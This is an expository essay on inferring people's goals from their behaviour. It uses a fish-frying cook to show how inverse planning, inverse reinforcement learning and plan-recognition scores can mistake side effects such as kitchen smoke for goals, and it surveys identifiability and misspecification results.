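# Telling goals from side effects when inferring what people want from what they do

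## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and four kinds of outcome

Goal inference is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. For example, if a cook fries fish every Friday and the kitchen fills with smoke each time, an observer who sees only the frying and its results must decide whether the cook wants the fish or the smoke. Most people would immediately say the fish, but that answer draws on a lot of background knowledge about fish, smoke and cooks. A computer program has only as much of that knowledge as its designers put in. If its list of possible goals includes a smoky kitchen, the cook's behaviour fits that goal rather well, because frying fish in very hot oil is a dependable way to fill a kitchen with smoke.

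Most current work on the problem, in psychology and in artificial intelligence, uses some form of *inverse planning*. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out what to do. It starts from what someone did and estimates, for each goal they might have had, how likely a roughly rational planner with that goal would have been to act that way. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed this as an account of how people make sense of one another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) set out the fuller version that later work builds on and tested it against human judgements.

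### The calculation

The observer first needs a description of the situation. Baker and colleagues use a Markov decision problem, a standard format in the mathematics of planning. It has a *state*, which records everything relevant about the world at a given moment (whether the fish is raw, whether the pan is hot, how much smoke is in the air), a set of *actions* open to the person, and a causal model of how each action changes the state. It also has rewards and costs, which together determine the *utility* of each action. In golf, one of their examples, the state includes the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, the causal model covers the uncertainty about where a difficult shot will land, and each stroke has a cost of one.

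In the most basic version of the framework, a goal is to bring about a particular state of the environment. Each action the person takes carries a small penalty until the environment reaches that state. A rational person therefore takes the route with the lowest total penalty.

Given all this, the observer applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

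P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the person has a certain goal, given what they did. The last term is the *prior*, the probability of that goal before anyone has seen the person act. The middle term is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed actions if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for every candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

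Models use different priors. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from situations described in words, gives a higher prior to goals that are easier to reach from where the person is standing. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts with every hypothesis equally probable. The prior matters most when the observed actions are about equally likely under two goals, which happens often. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a head chef who sends someone for two raw eggs is a step closer to both a frittata and a soufflé.

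Calculating the likelihood requires a rule for how people choose. People are usually assumed to be *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. If they were instead assumed to always take the best action, a single slip or detour would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero.

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

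Here a is the action, s the state and g the goal. Q(s, a, g) is the total utility the person can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting sensibly towards g. The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ in the *option set*, which contains all the actions available to the person in the observer's model. The probability of frying therefore depends on what else the observer thinks the cook could have done that evening.

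The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utility. Suppose the cook has two options and one is better by one unit of utility. With β at 0, she chooses at random. With β at 1, she picks the better option about 73% of the time, at 2 about 88%, and at 5 more than 99%. Chandra and colleagues use a value of 2. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a high β fits efficient behaviour very well but erratic behaviour very badly, while a low β fits nearly all behaviour moderately well but none of it closely. To get the probability of a series of actions, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

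The rule is a convenient simplification. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, which uses it, notes that it covers unsystematic departures from the best action but leaves out other ways in which people are only approximately rational. For example, the rule fits a cook who hesitates at random, but not one who always overheats the oil because she misjudges the dial.

### Plan recognition and inverse reinforcement learning

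Computer scientists were working on this task, which they called *plan recognition*, before psychologists took up inverse planning. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) defines plan recognition as inferring an agent's plan from observed actions, and the recogniser usually picks from a given list of candidates. Baker and colleagues describe the classic systems as logical ones, in which programmers wrote out scripts and hierarchies of tasks and the system checked whether the observed behaviour was sufficient or necessary for achieving a given goal. Designers of later, probabilistic versions had to supply the probability of each action under each goal in advance, or estimate it from a large store of recorded behaviour. Inverse planning derives those probabilities from the assumption that people act efficiently, so it can score behaviour in situations that nobody has recorded.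 Many plan recognisers now use Bayes' rule as well, and the two fields differ mostly in history and purpose.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is more ambitious and tries to recover a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every state or action according to how much the person gains or loses there. A goal in the sense above is a simple reward function, with a small constant penalty until one state holds and zero afterwards. A more detailed function could represent that the cook likes fish a lot and slightly dislikes smoke. The extra detail also leaves more room for error, since the inferred function might be right about the fish and still assign a positive value to the smoke.

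All of these methods use people's actions and the results of those actions, but how much they rely on each can vary widely. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* presents a method that needs only a single snapshot of the scene and no actions. Someone who walks into the kitchen after the cook has turned off the stove is in the same position. The evidence then consists entirely of *reached states*, which are conditions that hold because of what the person did, whether or not the person wanted them.

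### Four kinds of outcome

The reached states in the kitchen stand in different relations to what the cook wants.

| Outcome | Kind | Does the cook expect it? | Does she act in order to bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plate of fried fish | Goal | Yes | Yes, for its own sake |
| Hot oil in the pan | Means | Yes | Yes, because it helps her get the fish |
| Smoke in the kitchen | Foreseen side effect | Yes | No |
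| A fishy smell in the neighbour's washing | Unforeseen side effect | No | No |

Which kind an outcome is depends on the person as well as the outcome. For a different cook, who is smoking mackerel over wood chips, the smoke is a means. For a third, who wants to annoy a flatmate and doesn't care about dinner, it might be a goal. A side effect can also be welcome. If the Friday cook rather enjoys the smoke but would never light the stove for it, the smoke is still a side effect.

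A foreseen side effect is hard to tell from a goal because the cook's thoughts about the smoke and the fish are so similar. She has both in mind before she starts and is sure of both. The same problem arises in psychology for *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour. Experiments on how people control their movements suggest that people form internal representations of what their actions are likely to produce. This goes most of the way towards a common definition of goals as internal representations of desired states, but it doesn't explain what makes a state desired. People can expect an outcome without wanting it, so the cook's predictions alone will not reveal which of the two outcomes she is cooking for.

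The problem with unforeseen side effects lies in the observer's model. The 2009 models of Baker and colleagues assume that the person sees the whole environment, so her beliefs match the facts. The researchers present this as a simplification and sketch a more general scheme in which beliefs can differ from reality. Under the simplification, no side effect is ever unforeseen, so the cook in the model knows about the neighbour's washing and keeps frying.

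### The error

The error is to conclude that an outcome is probably the person's goal when it is a side effect, foreseen or unforeseen. In the kitchen example, the observer would conclude that the cook probably wants smoke.

Mistaking a means for a goal is usually less harmful than mistaking a side effect for one. If an assistant wrongly concludes that the cook's goal is hot oil and heats some for her, she can at least use it, whereas an assistant that concludes she wants smoke will try to make more of it.

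An observer can also be unsure without making an error. Chandra and colleagues generate animations in which a robot and a living cube of cheese move about a kitchen floor with one pink tile and one green tile. The robot may want a tile for itself, and it may also want to help the cheese, hinder it, or neither. In one animation the robot goes to the green tile, which blocks the cheese. A viewer cannot tell whether blocking the cheese was a goal or a side effect of wanting the tile and being indifferent to the cheese. The sensible response is to spread the probability over both explanations, and it would be an error to conclude that the robot meant to hinder the cheese without evidence that favours that explanation.

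Observers also infer wrong goals when plans fail, and the two problems are easy to confuse. Suppose the cook drops the fish on the floor and orders a pizza. Someone who infers her goal from the result will say that she wanted pizza all along. The outcome she intended never happened, so it is missing from the evidence. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case by modelling a person with limited planning ability who replans as she goes, and updating the inferred plans after each new action. The method recovered goals from sequences with failures and backtracking more accurately than the Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning methods it was compared with.

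A better model of the cook's mistakes does little to help with the smoke, because on an ordinary Friday the cook's plan succeeds and there is no mistake to explain. The difficulty is that the observer sees smoke as well as the fish on the plate.

### Why reliability looks like purpose

The smoke comes every week, which naturally seems like evidence that the cook wants it. Fritz Heider, the psychologist who founded the study of how people explain one another's behaviour, held that people recognise purpose by *equifinality*, the ability to reach the same end by different means. Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, summarise him as saying that an action looks intentional when it can reach its goal in different ways, and motivated when it persists towards that goal. A recurring outcome provides the constant end, but the observer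 may never have had a chance to see whether the means vary.

The idea is older than Heider. James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, compares iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. With a clear path, both go straight to their target and arrive equally reliably. The difference appears when something is in the way. Filings press for ever against a card placed over the magnet, whereas Romeo climbs a wall to reach Juliet, because with him "it is the end which is fixed". Laboratory rats also change how they move to reach the same end. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* recounts an experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which rats learned to swim through a maze for food. When a raised floor forced them to wade instead, they needed one run to adjust and then did as well as before.

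When a cook fries fish, smoke follows from the hot oil by a fixed path, and nobody has to steer it. The fish dinner, however, is something she defends against disturbances. If the shop has no cod, she buys haddock, and if the gas fails, she gets out a camping stove. But if a landlord fits an extractor fan and the smoke disappears, she keeps frying and doesn't try to bring it back. Bayes' rule accounts for the difference, because evidence separates two goals only so far as the goals predict different actions. If wanting fish and wanting smoke predict frying equally well, fifty identical Fridays separate them no better than one. The fan separates them because a cook who wanted smoke would switch it off. Researchers have shown human observers disturbances of this sort in experiments. Defence also has limits as evidence. The cook will relight the gas to keep her oil hot, so what she defends may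 be a means, and she may fail to defend something she wants because she can't.

One school of thought defines goals without reference to wanting. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* adopts the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's maxim that "the purpose of the system is what a system does", and counts a direction as a system's goal if the system moves that way under a variety of circumstances. This definition may be as good as anyone can ask for when the system is a network of chemical reactions. But if we have watched a cook only on ordinary Fridays, it would make smoke as much her purpose as fish. The requirement of varied circumstances prevents this mistake only if we have also observed her when conditions were different.

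People seem willing to attribute a mind to something on less evidence than this. In one experiment, Pohl and colleagues showed 80 participants videos of two small wheeled robots among scattered white boxes. One robot always stopped in the gap between the two boxes that were closest together, and the other stopped beside any of the remaining boxes. Participants rated the first robot higher on agency, efficiency and ability to learn. They had seen it arrive at the same kind of place each time, but had not seen it find its way back after someone had closed the gap.

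## Why the Bayesian score favours outcomes a person produces but does not want

Suppose the cook has four options on a Friday evening. Frying fish costs her 2 units of effort and produces a dinner and smoke. Baking the fish costs 3 and produces a dinner without smoke. Burning toast costs 1 and produces smoke and nothing worth eating. Doing nothing costs 0 and produces neither. Any outcome she wants is worth 5 units to her, and β, which sets how closely her choices follow utility, is 1. She knows what each option produces, so the smoke is a foreseen side effect. (A later section adds beliefs to the same example.)

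The utility of an option is the value of the wanted outcomes it produces, minus its cost. For a cook who wants only dinner, frying has a utility of 5 − 2 = 3, baking 2, burning toast −1 and doing nothing 0. The exponentials of these utilities are 20.09, 7.39, 0.37 and 1.00, which add up to 28.84, so the probability that she fries is 20.09 / 28.84, or about 0.70. The table shows the utility of each option, with its probability in brackets, under four hypotheses about what she wants.

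| What the cook wants | Fry | Bake | Burn toast | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner only | 3 (0.696) | 2 (0.256) | −1 (0.013) | 0 (0.035) |
| Smoke only | 3 (0.265) | −3 (0.001) | 4 (0.721) | 0 (0.013) |
| Dinner and smoke | 8 (0.979) | 2 (0.002) | 4 (0.018) | 0 (under 0.001) |
| Dinner, and mildly dislikes smoke (−0.5) | 2.5 (0.586) | 2 (0.355) | −1.5 (0.011) | 0 (0.048) |

Frying counts against the hypothesis that the cook wants only smoke, because she would then usually burn toast, which is easier. Frying is most probable if she wants both dinner and smoke. Even if she actually wants only dinner, each fried dinner favours "wants both" over "wants only dinner" by about 1.4 to 1, because the probability of frying is 0.979 under the first hypothesis and 0.696 under the second. After five fried dinners in a row, the ratio is about 5.5 to 1. If she actually wants dinner and slightly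 dislikes the smoke, five fried dinners favour "wants both" over the true hypothesis by about 13 to 1.

An observer who starts with the four hypotheses equally probable and watches five fried dinners will end up about 79% confident that the cook wants both dinner and smoke. The hypothesis that the cook wants only dinner gets 14%, and the hypothesis that the cook wants dinner and mildly dislikes smoke gets 6%. In this most persistent form of the error, the observer correctly infers that the cook wants the fish but adds a goal the cook doesn't have.

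### Where the advantage comes from

Part of the advantage arises because a cook who wants both outcomes has 10 units at stake instead of 5, and people with more at stake are more predictable under the Boltzmann rule. We can remove this effect by holding the total at 5 and making dinner and smoke worth 2.5 each. Frying then has a utility of 3 for both cooks, but its probability is still higher for the cook who wants both outcomes, at 0.767, and the ratio is about 1.1 to 1. The remaining advantage arises because frying is the only option that produces both outcomes, so the alternatives are worse overall for someone who wants both. If the cook fries every Friday for a year, this ratio compounds to odds of roughly 150 to 1.

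The same thing happens with any outcome and any set of options. Let w be the value that the observer supposes the person places on some outcome. Under the Boltzmann rule, raising w slightly changes the log-probability of the observed action a at the rate

∂ log P(a) / ∂w = β · (f(a) − F)

Here f(a) is 1 if the action produces the outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and F is the probability, under the observer's model, that the person would choose an option that produces it. F can't be more than 1, so the rate is never negative for an outcome that the action did produce. If the observer supposes that the cook values the smoke a little more, her frying never becomes less probable and usually becomes more probable. The same is true of the sizzling noise, the greasy hob and every other result of frying on the observer's list.

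Over many Fridays, the data raise the estimated value of smoke if smoke appears more often than the observer's model predicted, and lower it if smoke appears less often. If the cook wants only dinner, the model predicts smoke on about 71% of Fridays, but this cook produces it on 100% of them. If the only explanation the observer considers for the excess is that the cook likes smoke, the observer will infer that the cook likes smoke.

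The rule also leads an observer with the right model to the right answer if they keep watching. A cook who wants only dinner and chooses as the model assumes will bake about one Friday in four. A single baked dinner is about 105 times as probable under "dinner only" as under "wants both", which offsets the evidence from nearly fourteen fried ones. Five fried dinners in a row would have been a misleading run, and this cook produces such a run 16% of the time.

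A real cook, however, may never bake, either from habit or because they choose much more consistently than a β of 1 implies. With the values above, if smoke appears on more than about 93% of Fridays, the score keeps shifting from "dinner only" towards "wants both" as Fridays accumulate. This happens even with a cook who wants only dinner but has a true β of 3, because they fry on about 95% of Fridays.

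### What a prior against extra goals can repair

Making two goals less probable than one before seeing any behaviour solves the problem only for short records, because the prior is applied once and the factor of 1.4 is applied every Friday. If the observer starts at 10 to 1 in favour of "dinner only", "wants both" overtakes it at the seventh fried dinner. A prior of 1,000 to 1 lasts through 20 fried dinners, and one of a million to 1 lasts through 41, which is less than a year of Fridays.

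The observer could make the penalty on "wants both" grow with each observation. To keep rejecting "wants both" permanently, the observer would have to multiply the penalty by about 1.4 every Friday. But when a cook does want smoke as well as dinner, the evidence for her second goal grows by slightly less than that on average, so the observer would also reject "wants both" when it is true.

When two explanations of a person's behaviour have equal likelihoods, more data won't change their relative odds, which stay as the prior set them. A prior against extra goals doesn't help to decide whether a cook wants dinner or smoke, since each explanation involves a single goal. Knowing that people rarely want smoky kitchens would help, but the observer can't learn that from the cook's behaviour.

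### When the option set is wrong

The dinner and smoke hypotheses tie exactly if the observer's model contains only two options, frying and doing nothing. A designer might well end up with this set by listing what the cook has been seen to do. Whether she wants dinner or smoke, frying then has a utility of 3 and doing nothing has a utility of 0, so the probability of frying is 0.953 either way and no amount of data can separate the two hypotheses. In this model dinner and smoke always occur together, so only the sum of their values affects the cook's choices. A dinner worth 5.5 and smoke worth −0.5 would fit just as well.

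Option sets of intermediate size can be worse than the smallest one.

| Options in the observer's model | P(fry) if she wants dinner only | P(fry) if she wants smoke only | What one fried dinner favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fry, bake, burn toast, do nothing | 0.70 | 0.27 | Dinner, 2.6 to 1 |
| Fry, burn toast, do nothing | 0.94 | 0.27 | Dinner, 3.5 to 1 |
| Fry, bake, do nothing | 0.71 | 0.95 | Smoke, 1.3 to 1 |
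| Fry, do nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |

If the designer includes baking in the model but forgets that toast burns, the evidence favours smoke over dinner as the cook's goal. She fried dinner when she could have baked it, which counts against dinner. Burning toast would have given her smoke without dinner, but the model lacks that option, so nothing counts against smoke. After five fried dinners, the observer favours smoke alone as the goal by about 4.4 to 1.

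The observer can also go wrong by assuming the cook has an option she lacks. Suppose her oven is broken and the observer doesn't know. She wants only dinner, so she fries on about 94% of Fridays, and there is smoke on 95% of Fridays because she occasionally burns toast. The observer thinks she is choosing not to bake, and grows more confident each week that she likes smoke.

The comparison with baking has so much influence in this example because it isolates the smoke. With β at 1, the ratio of fried dinners to baked ones is exp(1 + w), where w is the value of smoke to the cook and the 1 is baking's disadvantage before smoke is counted. If she is indifferent to smoke, she fries about 2.7 times for each time she bakes. If she mildly dislikes it, the ratio is 1.6, and if she wants it as much as dinner, it is about 400. A later section covers psychologists' experiments on whether human observers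 use such forgone options.

### What unlimited behaviour leaves open

In the kitchen example, the observer knows a lot in advance, including the costs and that the values of dinner and smoke add up. Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts with less. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible when the observer has unlimited data. They call the reward function *partially identifiable* if more than one remains. They prove that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person whose β the observer knows determines the reward function up to exactly two kinds of change.

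One of these is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ(s) is any number assigned to state s, and γ is the rate at which the person discounts later rewards. The cook gets a bonus when she enters a state and loses it when she leaves. The observer can't distinguish a cook who enjoys having hot oil in the pan, and is equally sorry when she is done with it, from one who feels nothing about oil. So even with perfect data, the observer can confuse means with goals.

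The other change redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average. It also allows any reward for *impossible* results, which matters more for side effects. In a kitchen without an extractor fan, frying never produces fish without smoke, so the cook's behaviour is consistent with her placing any value on fried fish without smoke. The kitchen calculation avoided this problem only under the assumption that the values add together.

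Inferring a reward in one environment and using it in another is therefore risky. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the new environment responds differently to the person's actions, the inferred reward can take any value for the actions whose results have changed. The proof relies on letting rewards depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself, which is necessary to describe a cook who cares about smoke. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no estimation method can distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, so more data from the old kitchen won't help.

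Watching the person in a different kitchen can help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that observing someone in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity. The reward may not need to be fully identified. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee that an inferred reward will transfer, even when part of the reward remains unknown.

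The environments have to differ in a way that separates the hypotheses being compared, though. If a fan removes all the smoke, then for the observer who considers only frying and doing nothing, one fried dinner favours "wants dinner" over "wants smoke" by about 8 to 1, where years of Fridays had favoured neither. The same dinner is almost no evidence against "wants both", because a cook who wants both will still fry for the sake of dinner. To test that hypothesis, the observer should let the cook control the fan. A cook who wants both would almost always switch it off, but one who cares only about dinner is indifferent and leaves it running half the time, so a single smokeless fry-up counts against "wants both" by more than 70 to 1.

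Villin and colleagues automate this kind of choice. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment where behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it learned rewards that transferred as well as those from the methods they compared it with, using up to five times fewer demonstrations. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so someone must already have included smoke as a feature.

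### When the observer doesn't know how the person plans

All of this assumes the Boltzmann rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

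Without further assumptions, we cannot infer what a person wants from their behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. So whatever an assistant does based on the inferred reward, the person might have a reward function for which the assistant's behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

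Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out silly ones. All three of their counterexamples can be adapted to the cook. She might want nothing and fry fish regardless. She might value frying on Fridays in itself and always do what she values most at that moment. Or she might hate frying on Fridays and always do what she hates most. Each of these takes barely more words than a description of her behaviour. The sensible account, in which she wants dinner, tolerates smoke and misjudges the dial, takes many more. A complete account would also have to quantify her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The account would have to include how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

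Simplicity depends on the language used to write the descriptions, and their argument assumes a reasonable language without being able to define one. Their claim that sensible accounts are complex is also a conjecture, supported by examples. But another of their results doesn't depend on this conjecture. If we take any sensible account of the cook, reverse the sign of every reward, and replace her planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, the behaviour is identical and the description is hardly any longer. So we can't use simplicity even to distinguish wanting dinner from wanting to avoid it.

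The fan would not help either, because a planner can produce any behaviour in the new kitchen too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want and how rational they are, so they must share assumptions of this kind. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption, and a prior against extra goals is useful in the kitchen only because of it.

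### How wrong the model of behaviour can be

Nobody is exactly Boltzmann-rational, so it matters how far a person can depart from the rule before the inference fails. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this for two standards of success. The weaker requires only that the inferred reward function has the same best course of action as the true one, while the stronger requires that it ranks every possible course of action correctly.

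Their main theorem for the weaker standard guarantees that an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour will get the best course of action right if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. Otherwise, the guarantee fails. These conditions are fairly loose, since the person's mistakes can follow almost any pattern as long as they are less common than the best choice.

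Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only errors in β. If the observer assumes that β is 1 when it is really 3, the inferred values and costs are all three times too large, but the ranking doesn't change. This doesn't help the observer in the kitchen, where the costs are fixed in advance and every wanted outcome is worth exactly 5. Because these numbers can't be scaled up, the observer attributes the cook's extra consistency to a liking for smoke. An observer who assumes that people always act optimally has no guarantee under either standard if that assumption is wrong in any way.

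Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly every plausible model of behaviour loses its guarantees if the observer is wrong about what actions lead to or how much the person discounts the future. The broken oven is an error of the first kind, because the observer thinks that putting fish in it leads to dinner. The analysis in their 2023 paper did not separate small errors in the inferred reward from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error as a distance from 0, for reward functions that rank everything identically, to 1. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate or the effects of actions can produce a distance of 0.5, which means the inferred and true reward functions are nearly unrelated. They also mention earlier work by Freedman and colleagues in which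 being wrong about the person's available options was catastrophic in some cases.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. If a cook barely cares what happens, she chooses among her four options almost at random, and a tiny change in how often she chooses each one can reverse the order of her inferred preferences. This is less worrying in practice, because she also loses little if someone gets her preferences wrong.

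These are worst-case results that allow the reward function to take nearly any form. Skalse and Abate point out that some of the problems might disappear if the observer could restrict which reward functions are possible, for example to *sparse* ones, in which few things matter. Banning extra goals is one such restriction, and it helps only if the true reward function is sparse.

Villin and colleagues reach a milder conclusion for one kind of mistake. If the person is slightly less rational than the model assumes, their guarantees still hold, with an added error proportional to how far her behaviour falls short. The two findings are compatible because Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions, while Villin and colleagues measure the loss from acting on the inferred reward in environments whose workings the observer knows. In the broken oven example, the observer lacks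 that knowledge.

The observer may get no warning that anything is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a mistaken model of behaviour still yields a well-defined reward function, but that function may not be the person's own.

### Wrong assumptions about information and options

Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples of such mistakes in a post for an online series on value learning. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone else takes a drug that is widely known not to work. Perhaps he thinks it works, perhaps he picked up the wrong pills, or perhaps he wants the side effects, and an observer can't tell which from the act alone. A third person keeps forgetting her passwords, and a program monitoring her keyboard might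 infer that she likes resetting them.

Steinhardt and Evans give the same warning about observers who credit a person with an option she doesn't have, as with the broken oven.

They also explain why a system can predict well and still make these errors. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys the task, and so predicts she will keep doing it, is right 99% of the time. A system that understands her plan but gets a few details wrong may do worse. One objection is that the details of her behaviour would reveal her plan, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who read for fun. They find this reasonable but not fully persuasive, because simple models have sometimes predicted better than models closer to the real mechanism. The objection seems even weaker for the smoke, because a cook who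 wants only the fish and a cook who wants both the fish and the smoke may move the pan in exactly the same way.

An observer's records may also lack something the decision-maker could see, a problem Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) address in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A doctor's choice may have been close to the best available given what was visible at the bedside but look poor in the file, and standard methods will then infer misleading rewards. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the choices look optimal. In the kitchen example, it might suggest that the cook knew something about the oven, but it can't establish that she did, because a real taste for smoke would leave the same record. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds a similar ambiguity in an agent's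 beliefs about the world, so an observer can't simply infer the cook's beliefs from her behaviour first and her goals afterwards.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and colleagues respond to their own results by noting that a wrong inference need not lead to a wrong action. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision, it doesn't matter which one the observer picks. For example, an assistant that takes over the cooking in the same kitchen should fry fish whether the cook wants only dinner, wants both dinner and smoke, or wants dinner and mildly dislikes smoke, because frying has the highest utility in all three cases.

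The reply fails once circumstances change. Suppose the cook has run out of oil and can't fry. If she wants only dinner, her best remaining option is to bake, with a utility of 2. If she wants both, her best option is to burn toast, with a utility of 4. An assistant that has watched her fry dinner five times and favours "wants both" by 5.5 to 1 will maximise expected utility by burning toast.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) offer a way to measure how much loss the ambiguity could cause in a given use. For each available choice, they find the largest loss it could cause under any reward function that fits the evidence. They then pick the choice whose largest loss is smallest. If that loss is still too big for the purpose, the observer needs more evidence.

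Suppose the assistant without oil takes both hypotheses seriously and has to pick one option. Burning toast leaves the cook 3 units worse off if she wants only dinner. Baking leaves her 2 units worse off if she wants both dinner and smoke, because she would have preferred the toast. The cautious choice is therefore to bake, however many fried dinners the assistant has seen. Lazzati and Metelli's method ignores how probable each reward function is. This is an advantage here, though it usually looks like a weakness, because the smoke has distorted those probabilities.

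## When plan recognisers score a side effect as the goal

The kitchen calculation compared whole dinners. A plan recogniser uses the separate steps of one dinner, which provide evidence that the calculation left out. If the smoke appears halfway through and the cook carries on, wanting smoke doesn't explain the remaining steps.

In *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), Ramírez and Geffner showed how to use this evidence with ordinary planning software, which searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Their recogniser needs a list of candidate goals and a *domain model*, which lists the facts that can be true, the actions available, and what each action requires and changes. For each candidate, the software compares the cost of the lowest-cost plan with the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions in the observed order. The candidate stays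 on the list only if the two costs are equal.

This test makes no allowance for detours. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it a year later with a score:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (cost with O − cost without O)))

O is the observed sequence of actions and G is a candidate goal. "Cost with O" is the lowest cost of any plan for G that includes those actions in that order, and "cost without O" is the lowest cost of any plan for G that doesn't. The score is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and β again sets how strongly people favour lower-cost options. If the two costs are equal, the score is 0.5. If every plan for G includes the observed actions, the score is 1.

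In one of their examples, someone wanders across a grid towards one of six destinations. A straight move counts as length 1 and a diagonal one as about 1.4. The path isn't the shortest route to any of the six, so the earlier test would reject them all. After six moves, the path has added about 3.2 to the length of the trip to destination A and only 0.8 to the trip to C. With β at 1, A scores 0.04 and C scores 0.30.

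Comparing with the most efficient plan without the observed actions also raises the score of a candidate goal that is hard to reach without them. Suppose someone who can move only horizontally or vertically starts by going up. A destination directly above now scores higher than one above and to the left, because the route to the second could just as well have started with a step left. This is sensible, but a side effect's score can rise for the same reason if the observed actions are the easiest way to produce it.

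### Smoke as a candidate goal

Suppose dinner takes the cook six steps, each with a cost of 1. She puts a pan on the hob, pours in oil, heats it until it smokes, flours the fish, fries it, and carries it to the table. The model allows only this order. She could also have baked the fish in six steps, or fried it on a camping stove in seven, since she would have to fetch the stove first. Unlike the earlier example, this one has no toaster.

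If the observer has seen all six steps, the shortest plan for smoke that includes them has six steps. The shortest plan that doesn't include them all has three, because she could have stopped when the oil began to smoke. The difference is 3 and the score is about 0.05, so smoke is a poor explanation. Dinner scores 0.5, because baking would have taken as many steps as frying.

The smell of frying in the dining room is a side effect that appears only at the last step, when she carries the fish in. The lowest-cost plan for the smell that includes the observed actions costs 6, and the alternative, with the camping stove, costs 7. The difference of −1 gives the smell a score of 0.73, which is higher than dinner's. If the camping stove were already set up, the difference would be 0 and the smell would tie with dinner at 0.5.

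The table shows how the scores develop as the observer sees more of the plan, with β at 1.

| Steps seen so far | Smoke | Smell of frying in the dining room | Dinner | Dinner and smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Smoke scores higher than dinner as the cook's goal until the cook flours the fish. A recogniser that has to guess early, or that relies on a camera that misses the later steps, would therefore pick smoke. The result depends on whether the observer has seen the cook do anything that the side effect didn't require.

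When the observer has seen the whole plan, the side effect outscores the goal exactly when getting the side effect some other way would have had a higher cost than getting the goal some other way. Both outcomes are present at the end, so the cost with the observed actions is the same for both, the cost of what the cook did. The scores can therefore differ only through the cost of getting each outcome some other way, and they tie when those costs are equal.

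If the cook is efficient, a side effect that appears before the last step can't meet this condition, because she could have produced it in fewer steps by stopping early, but she couldn't have made dinner in fewer steps than she took. If she is inefficient, a side effect can score higher than dinner. Suppose she could have made dinner in four steps but took six. Dinner then scores 0.12, while a side effect that appears at the fifth step and can't be produced in fewer than five scores 0.27.

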